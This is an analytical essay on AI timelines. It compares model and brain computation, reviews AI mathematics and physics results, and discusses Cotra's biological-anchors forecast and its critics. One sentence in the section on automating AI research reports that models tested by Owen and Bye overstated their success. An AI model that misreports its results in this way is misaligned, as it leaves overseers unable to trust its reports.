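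Alpöge chose the initial approach. He says that by the end Claude was advancing far faster than he was, but the public record doesn't show which ideas came from whom. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a model can do with an expert than of what it can do alone. Other mathematical results needed less human expertise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several important open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and notes that people with no formal training in mathematics prompted some of the agents.

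Chandra and colleagues tested how well agents work without help on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. They collected the problems from specialists who knew the answers but had not published them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists from neighbouring fields much longer. With web search and programming tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of $2.33. The team had at first marked several of those 49 wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

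Without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46, which suggests that it has memorised much of the physics literature. But the problems required more than recall. One required calculating a quantity in a four-dimensional spacetime, when the closest published calculation used five dimensions. Two weaker models copied the five-dimensional formulas and got it wrong. To solve it, an agent had to adapt the equations, write a program to solve them and avoid errors at points where the equations break down.

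Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, found more weaknesses when they changed the theoretical assumptions behind published results and asked five models what would follow. Without outside sources, the best model solved 74% of these problems and the worst 19%. Most of the models finished more problems with tools, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. Zhang and colleagues graded the parts of each solution as well as the whole. Chandra and colleagues checked only final answers, so their test may have missed some faulty reasoning.

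### How much computation they use

To produce a token, a language model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two FLOP per parameter. "Active" matters because many models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. The computing power needed to run one copy is therefore:

2 FLOP × active parameters × tokens per second

Companies rarely reveal the size of their best models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Outsiders can only guess at the size of leading closed models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov estimated that the Claude Opus 4 series has about 450 billion active parameters. The speeds in the table are assumptions, and fifty tokens per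 second is faster than most people read.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 50 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Claude Opus 4 series (Nesov's guess) | 450 billion | 50 | 5 × 10^13 |
| A hypothetical, much larger model | 2 trillion | 100 | 4 × 10^14 |

Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so the first model falls below it and the other two fall in its lower half. A simulation that followed released neurotransmitter molecules would need at least 10^21 FLOP/s, 2.5 million times as much as even the hypothetical model. The two-FLOP rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which can multiply the total several times on very long texts, but that is small compared with a factor of 2.5 million.

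Comparing rates could still mislead, because a model might need many more seconds than a person to do the same job. The physics test lets us compare the total computation used for a task. A top-end AI chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If renting one costs $4 an hour, $2.33 pays for 35 minutes, or at most about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. A physicist whose brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s would use about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in an eight-hour day. Simulating that physicist's neurotransmitters for the same eight hours would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $13 million at the same rental price. OpenAI may charge less than its costs, but surely not millions of times less.

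Even the Riemann proof probably needed little computation by this standard. Suppose Claude used a trillion active parameters and each of the 17 million lines has 15 tokens. Writing them out once would take about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. If Claude processed a thousand times as much text while finding the proof, the total would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would run a chemical simulation of one brain for less than nine minutes.

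Training takes far more computation than any single task. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

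A chemical simulation running at 10^21 FLOP/s would use 10^26 FLOP in about 28 hours of simulated life, and about 10^30 in thirty years of learning. But a brain equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, a figure within Carlsmith's range, would use only about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years. A model trained with close to 10^26 FLOP therefore needed up to a hundred times as much computation as that brain.

Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic's largest models took more than 10^26. He expects one planned for 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27. The disclosed figure covers only the training of the released model, and companies also use a great deal of computation for experiments and for generating training material. Even a hundred times 10^26 would be well below 10^30.

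Language models get their intelligence from brains in the sense that they learn from text that people wrote, much as people learn most of their mathematics from other people. This may explain why the models can do so much without anything like a childhood. But Humbali's claim is about what a computer has to simulate, and a physics textbook contains no information about which molecules crossed which synapses in its author's head.

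### Does the computation needed keep falling?

Programs already produce proofs and do physics calculations using less than about 10^21 FLOP/s. That would be impossible if no program could do the brain's work more simply than a chemical simulation does. Past improvements in algorithms also help us estimate how much computation the first working design will waste.

In 2012, a network called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs had. Researchers at OpenAI later retrained newer networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and by 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less computation for training. In 2012, someone reasoning like Humbali could have argued that AlexNet was the only existence proof of such accuracy, so nobody could rule out needing all of its computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes the OpenAI result and a longer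 record from a different field. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial programs took to solve a standard set of planning and scheduling problems on unchanged hardware halved about every 13 months, which made them nearly 700,000 times faster over the 21 years.

Recent estimates of yearly efficiency gains are higher for the most advanced AI systems than for AlexNet. Astral Codex Ten gives a threefold gain per year, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold. Kaplan believes better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. He thinks a company could stay among the leaders without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP, although it would still need a lot of computing power for research.

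The compute needed for a given ability does not necessarily fall three- or sixfold each year at these rates. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and are useful only in large ones. In his made-up example, a technique saves about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and three-quarters at 10^25. An estimate based on the largest systems may therefore overstate how much an older, smaller system could have gained. Progress on a particular task also slows once researchers have found the easy savings, so each task may well require some minimum amount of compute.

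It is also hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models predict text from the company's own code. Since early 2026, the error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. The figures don't show whether the amount of computation stayed the same, so we can't tell from them how much of the faster improvement came from better algorithms.

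Anthropic's figures allow a slightly cleaner comparison. Three successive versions of its Sonnet model, from June 2024 to February 2025, had the same error in predicting text, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.5. The improvement must have come mostly from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, rather than from a base model that predicts text better. Reinforcement learning also takes computation, and models that reason at length use more of it on each answer.

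This evidence shows that the first working method often uses far more computation than a task requires, even when its designers were trying to be efficient. It can't show that the brain wastes computation, because all of it concerns artificial networks, and most of it concerns training them rather than running them.

### What the systems still can't do

A defender of Humbali can accept every result so far and reply, with real evidence, that none of these systems is fully general. Proving theorems and finishing calculations are only some of the things people do. If the missing abilities depend on brain chemistry, the low computation figures are for something less than general intelligence.

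Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could invent a new way to train AI. They chose a recent method, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper describing it to develop something that worked as well. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human-designed method did. Owen and Bye add that the models overstated their success.

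This is only one method, and the comparison is unusually hard because the human researchers published an idea that had worked. A different team with the same budget might not have matched it either. But a capable researcher should at least report a failure accurately.

AI systems also have weaknesses in ordinary office work, and high test scores evidently don't guarantee that they will do it reliably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of them lead its index of AI capabilities.

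Physicists have noticed a different gap, in how agents choose research problems. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has found a problem worth solving and turned it into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. When a problem turns out to be too hard, agents are also not good at switching to an easier one that is still worth solving, as a good physicist would. Chandra and colleagues could not measure either weakness and don't predict that either will last, but they think these weaknesses may help explain why agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026.

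Whether AI systems can learn on the job is also disputed. An employee gradually gets better at a particular job, while a language model with fixed parameters has to rely on notes and whatever text it can take in at once. Physical work is another gap, but it is less relevant because general intelligence concerns cognitive tasks, and people who can't move their limbs still have general intelligence.

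### How far the argument has to retreat

Anyone who uses these gaps to defend the requirement has to give up the claim that difficult thinking in general needs a chemical simulation. They would be left with the narrower claim that choosing good problems, inventing methods, working reliably for long periods and learning from experience need one, even though proving the Riemann hypothesis did not.

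The narrower claim also requires the remaining abilities to need far more computation than the ones AI has mastered. They could easily be harder to compute, since computing tasks often differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. If they needed a thousand times as much computation as a model with 450 billion active parameters running at 50 tokens per second, the total would be about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, still within Carlsmith's range. To reach 10^21 FLOP/s, they would need about twenty million times as much computation as that model.

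Thagard's view that emotions direct people towards problems worth solving is the most plausible link to brain chemistry. The physicists' complaint about agents' taste in problems fits this view surprisingly well, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, and a computer can check a proof much more easily than it can judge whether a problem is interesting. This would also explain why models are strongest at the kinds of work they now do best. Even if Thagard is right, a program might only need a substitute for what emotions do, or at most to simulate the levels of the chemicals involved.

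A defender of simulation might make a stronger case by starting from Christiano's suggestion that the brain is close to the best possible design for at least one demanding task. Evolution had far longer to improve vision and movement than mathematics, so a program's success at mathematics may reveal little about how much computation these older skills require. This is a good reason not to treat a theorem-proving program as the equal of a whole brain, but it gives no reason to simulate molecules.

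Whichever ability the defender chooses, the argument requires that the chemistry matter for that ability and not for others. A mathematician uses the same neurotransmitters, and largely the same kinds of neurons, to choose a problem as to solve it. Computers have now done much of the solving without anything that resembles a neurotransmitter. Someone who thinks choosing a problem does require the chemistry needs to identify a chemical process that it depends on and that a simpler calculation can't replace, and neither Thagard nor anyone else has done so.

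## How much weight should a forecast give to the possibility?

Humbali can keep arguing without identifying a chemical process. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he asks, "What if it's true? How can you know?" Nobody can prove him wrong, because AI systems still lack some human abilities, and no theory of intelligence rules out that these depend on the brain's molecules. But a forecaster doesn't need proof, only estimates of how probable Humbali's claim is and how much later AI would arrive if it were true.

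### Possible or probable?

Eliezer replies that an idea can be possible, and even hard to refute, without being at all probable. For example, nobody about to drop a phone can refute the idea that aliens will make it rise because they enjoy surprising people who trust gravity, yet the phone falls. How many such ideas a person can't refute depends partly on how much that person knows, so Humbali's failure to see what is wrong with an idea is no reason for a better-informed person to take it seriously.

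Anyone can claim to be better informed, so this reply is easy to abuse. Eliezer's more useful practical advice is to look for a model that makes narrower predictions and, if the search fails, to spread probability over all the outcomes instead of dwelling on one. General intelligence could need far less computation than the brain uses, or far more. Humbali worries that the brain's chemistry might be indispensable, but he never considers that a home computer from 1995 might be enough, which he can't refute either.

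Later in the dialogue, Humbali argues that uncertainty by itself should push a forecast later. Eliezer expects AI sooner than Open Philanthropy does and concentrates his probability in fewer years. Humbali says that, to the extent Eliezer might be wrong, he should spread his probability over more years, which would push back his median. Eliezer replies that a forecast with a median 50,000 years away is spread very widely, but implies about 99% confidence that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali admits that this would be overconfident. Doubt about a forecast is a reason to move it later only if there is also a reason to think it is too early.

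### Why some what-ifs deserve more weight

Eliezer takes the worry about long-term potentiation more seriously than Humbali's worry about molecules. When Humbali asks how he can tell the two worries apart, Eliezer cites his experience of times when he and others turned out to be wrong.

Experience of this kind can be valuable, but other people can't check it, and Yudkowsky's record is mixed. In the same dialogue, he suspects that enlarging GPT-3 without changing its design would produce something like GPT-4 and then stall. He also doubts that mixture-of-experts, a technique in which only part of a network works on each piece of text, will lead anywhere, but DeepSeek-V3 uses it. His guess about GPT is harder to judge because companies have since added much reinforcement learning and written reasoning to the original design. He also recalls predicting in 1999 that AI would surpass people by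 about 2020. These predictions were about the progress of AI, so they are weak evidence about his judgement of neurotransmitters, but they show why other people need a test they can apply themselves.

Explicit criteria support the same contrast:

| Criterion | Long-term potentiation needs more computation than assumed | Every neurotransmitter molecule matters |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true | A known process does more than neuroscientists thought, and is hard to summarise | Single molecules affect thinking, no summary can replace them, and no other design works |
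| Similar surprises in the past | Dendrites and glial cells turned out to do more than many researchers had assumed | No known ability that a program can have only by tracking molecules |
| What we should observe | Models with simple learning rules fail to learn as animals do | Mild drugs ruin reasoning, and programs without the chemistry fail at difficult thinking |
| Possible computation | Perhaps 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^21 to 10^43 FLOP/s |

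The number of conditions matters because their probabilities multiply. Suppose a forecaster generously gives each of the three conditions for Humbali's claim a one-in-five chance, assuming that the ones before it hold. The claim's probability is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. This method can mislead, because a critic can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. But Humbali's claim does require all three conditions, because if any one fails, a computer can be generally intelligent without tracking every molecule.

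Observations should then change the figure. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave the chemical requirement a probability of 3%, and thought that if it held, programs without the chemistry would be only a tenth as likely to prove major theorems by 2026 as they would be otherwise. The proofs should lower their 3% to about 0.3%. These numbers are only illustrative. A defender could avoid most of the reduction by claiming that the chemistry is needed only for the abilities AI still lacks. But that narrower claim should have had a lower probability from the start, because few people in 2020 would have picked out exactly those abilities.

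Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed, whatever the reason. A literal need to follow neurotransmitter molecules is only one possible reason, so 10% is a rough ceiling on its probability.

### From extra computation to extra years

If the computation available to AI projects grows by a steady factor each year, the delay is:

delay in years = log(extra factor) ÷ log(yearly growth)

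The fictional Moravec uses this reasoning when he says that an error of three orders of magnitude would delay the predicted date by only ten years. He assumes that computing power doubles every year, which multiplies it by about 1,000 in ten years. Growth has recently been faster. Astral Codex Ten reports that the computation used for the largest training runs has been growing 3.6-fold a year, through higher spending, cheaper chips and longer runs. Better algorithms have also made each FLOP about three times as useful every year, so effective computation has grown 10.7-fold a year.

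| Extra computation | Delay at 2-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10^5 times | 17 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| 10^8 times | 27 years | 14 years | 8 years |
| 10^28 times | 93 years | 50 years | 27 years |

Simulating a signal's passage across a synapse molecule by molecule takes between 10^5 and 10^8 times as much computation as spike counting allows. Simulating every molecule in the brain takes 10^43 FLOP/s, which is 28 orders of magnitude more than 10^15. The last column doesn't apply if Humbali is right, because algorithms improve largely when researchers find simpler ways to get the same result, and he supposes that there are none. Programmers could still write faster code for moving the molecules, but it would have to include every molecule.

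Even if simulating long-term potentiation, one of the brain's learning mechanisms, raised the requirement from 10^15 to 10^19 FLOP/s, the delay would be moderate. Computing power growing 3.6-fold a year would make up the difference in about seven years.

The formula is less reliable over long periods, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending. According to Epoch AI's summary of her forecast, Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would never exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. At that rate, falling prices alone would take 66 years to provide eight orders of magnitude more computation, and she expected the decline to end before then.

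Fifty years is also far too short for 28 orders of magnitude. A computer that performed 10^43 FLOP/s and erased one bit per operation would need about 3 × 10^22 watts, even if it used the least energy that physics allows at ordinary temperatures. That is more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the simulation would never run on conventional computers.

For the more modest simulation, which follows only released neurotransmitter, part of the delay has already passed, because the largest AI clusters of 2026 could in theory run it at the low end of the estimate. Thirty simulated years of learning would take 10,000 to 100,000 times the 10^26 FLOP that most recent Claude models stayed below. Reaching that much compute would take another seven to nine years at 3.6-fold annual growth, though engineers might well need longer to find out what to simulate.

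### Why forecasters should average dates

Suppose a forecaster gives a 97% chance that general intelligence needs 10^15 FLOP/s and a 3% chance that it needs 10^43. The median is 10^15, since far more than half the probability lies there. The mean is

0.97 × 10^15 + 0.03 × 10^43 ≈ 3 × 10^41 FLOP/s

With 3.6-fold annual growth, the mean requirement of 3 × 10^41 would be met about 48 years after a requirement of 10^15. A forecast that used this mean would give a 3% possibility almost the same effect as a certainty. Reducing the 3% to 0.3% would hardly help, because it would lower the mean by only one order of magnitude and shorten the delay by less than two years.

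Converting each requirement into a date before averaging gives a very different answer. The forecast is then a 97% chance of no delay and a 3% chance of a 50-year delay, which averages 1.5 years. The answers differ because computing power grows exponentially. Each tenfold increase in the requirement adds the same number of years to the delay, but it adds ten times as much to the average FLOP/s as the previous tenfold increase did. Average FLOP/s is therefore little use for predicting when the first machine will arrive, though it would be useful to someone who had promised to pay for however much computing power turned out to be necessary.

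If one possible arrival date is "never", even a tiny chance of it makes the average date infinite, so it is safer to average the probability of arrival by each year. If a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and then decides there is a 3% chance that it can't arrive this century, the new probability is 0.97 × 50%, or 48.5%. The result is the same whether the requirement that rules out AI this century is 10^43 or 10^60.

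### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020) handled very large requirements in this way in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy usually called "Biological Anchors". She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That milestone differs from general intelligence, but an AI system with all human cognitive abilities would probably reach it. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and then estimated when a project could afford that much.

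She considered six hypotheses about the training computation, each tied in some way to biology. Some of the medians below come from Epoch AI's summary.

| Hypothesis | What determines the training computation | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
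| Genome | A similar network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis implies | – | 10% |

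The three "horizon" hypotheses use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs while processing what a person would process in a second. Cotra's central estimate was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she thought engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than the brain. H is the horizon, which is how many of these seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs. P is its number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and Cotra estimated K and α from existing networks.

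Cotra was most uncertain about H. A model might get feedback on each word, or only after finishing a project that takes years. Her range for H, from one second to a billion seconds, spans nine orders of magnitude. Raising F from 10^16 to 10^21, enough to track released neurotransmitter, would add only five. The medium-horizon estimate would rise to 3 × 10^39 FLOP, still below the evolution hypothesis. Her range of compute estimates is therefore wide enough to include a modest version of Humbali's simulation, even though none of her hypotheses includes brain chemistry.

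A simulation of every molecule would fall in the last row. Cotra couldn't estimate how much computation that row would require, so she drew an arbitrary curve for it on her chart. She called the curve's location "completely irrelevant", because she assumed that a requirement so large would mean no transformative AI this century. The 10% she gave the row simply lowers the probability for every year. She thought 25% would also be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would justify 50%. One of her reasons was that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution had used to produce those abilities.

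Epoch AI summarizes Cotra's forecast as about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. If she had set aside another 3% for Humbali's possibility, the 2050 figure would have fallen to between 45% and 46%, and the median of 2052 would have moved by about a year. Her other assumptions mattered far more. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares her conservative settings, which gave a median of 2090, with her aggressive ones, which gave 2040.

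### Can biology limit the date?

Yudkowsky wrote his dialogue largely to attack this kind of forecast. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't estimate how much one needs from how much the other needs. He thinks comparing their computation seems less absurd than comparing their power consumption (the brain uses 20 watts) only because we know less about how either uses computation. Combining several such estimates doesn't help if all of them measure the wrong thing. He also points out that a median of 2050 was thirty years away in 2020, and that, according to a half-serious law credited to Charles Platt, forecasts always put AI thirty years away.

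If this objection is right, it counts even more strongly against Humbali, who makes the same comparison at a finer scale. But Yudkowsky has trouble saying which way Cotra's forecast is wrong. His fictional Open Philanthropy complains that he calls the estimate predictably too high but won't accept it as even a loose upper limit. Eliezer concedes "some justice" in this. He then says that one can learn very little from biological estimates about when AI will arrive, and that he expects it sooner because of his own, separate view of AI.

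Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defends a more limited use of the estimates in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra describes, and that computation is probably not the only obstacle. But he thinks her figures help show which dates would be surprising. On her projections, a project could afford by 2060 to train a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks with very long horizons. By 2100, it could afford as much computation as all animals have performed in the history of life. With that much computation and decades to invent better methods, he would be at least mildly surprised if nobody had built transformative AI.

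He translates this into a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He gives at least 10% for 2036, and says he would find it hard to understand anyone who went below 10% or above 50% for that year.

It is better to use the brain's computation as an upper limit than as a target, because an upper limit requires only that one affordable method works. A comment on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* argues that if AI has to meet several requirements, a forecaster should take the latest of their dates. By the same logic, if any one of several methods would be enough, the forecaster should take the earliest. Adding a neurotransmitter simulation to the list of methods therefore can't delay AI, however much computation it takes, and Humbali's argument works only if every other method fails.

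Karnofsky's limit is loose for this reason. Yudkowsky is right that it assumes the brute-force method, or something like it, would work, and large amounts of computation don't guarantee that. Karnofsky's own figures leave about a one-in-three chance of no transformative AI by 2100. That is easily large enough to include Humbali's possibility as well as more ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of suitable training data.

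### What went wrong with the forecast

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, roughly double her earlier figure. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a greater chance that training with short horizons would be enough.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the original forecast in February 2026 and concluded that Cotra's largest error was her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on OpenAI's AlexNet study, then assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks, where more remains to be discovered, than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had warned that she spent less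 time on this part of the model than on any other.

Alexander says the forecast had about twelve orders of magnitude to cross, counting from the largest training runs of 2020. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected growth of 3.6-fold a year with better algorithms included. By coincidence, this is the rate that computation has achieved without them. The delay formula gives:

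12 ÷ log 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or about 2042

12 ÷ log 10.7 ≈ 12 years, or about 2032

These rough dates are close to the results of Davidson's full model. Its median was 2043, which moved to 2030 when John Crox put in the measured growth rates.

The choice of biological hypotheses mattered much less. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest nearly cancel out, so a forecaster could keep only the estimate based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days and get almost the same dates. Alexander can't tell whether this was good design or luck. The test is also incomplete, since transformative AI hasn't arrived and 2030 is only a model's output. Still, the most important error made the forecast too late, and Humbali's worry would have made it even later.

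Alexander accuses some of the forecast's critics of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, a mistake much like Humbali's. They noticed that the model might be wrong and concluded that they could go on expecting nothing unusual. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, made the more useful criticism that Cotra used single fixed values instead of ranges for growth in algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices, which made the model too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

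Some newer forecasts estimate the computation required from the performance of AI systems instead of from the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a model that predicts when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. The model sets the computation required using time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. These horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks a system can do by how long they would take a human expert, and are different from Cotra's horizons.

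A forecaster who uses such measurements doesn't have to decide in advance which parts of the brain matter. If AI systems lacked a chemical process that general intelligence requires, their time horizons should eventually stop lengthening, however much computation companies added. A plateau could have other causes, but a long one would be a reason to give Humbali's possibility more weight. So far, progress has tended to exceed expectations. Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative.
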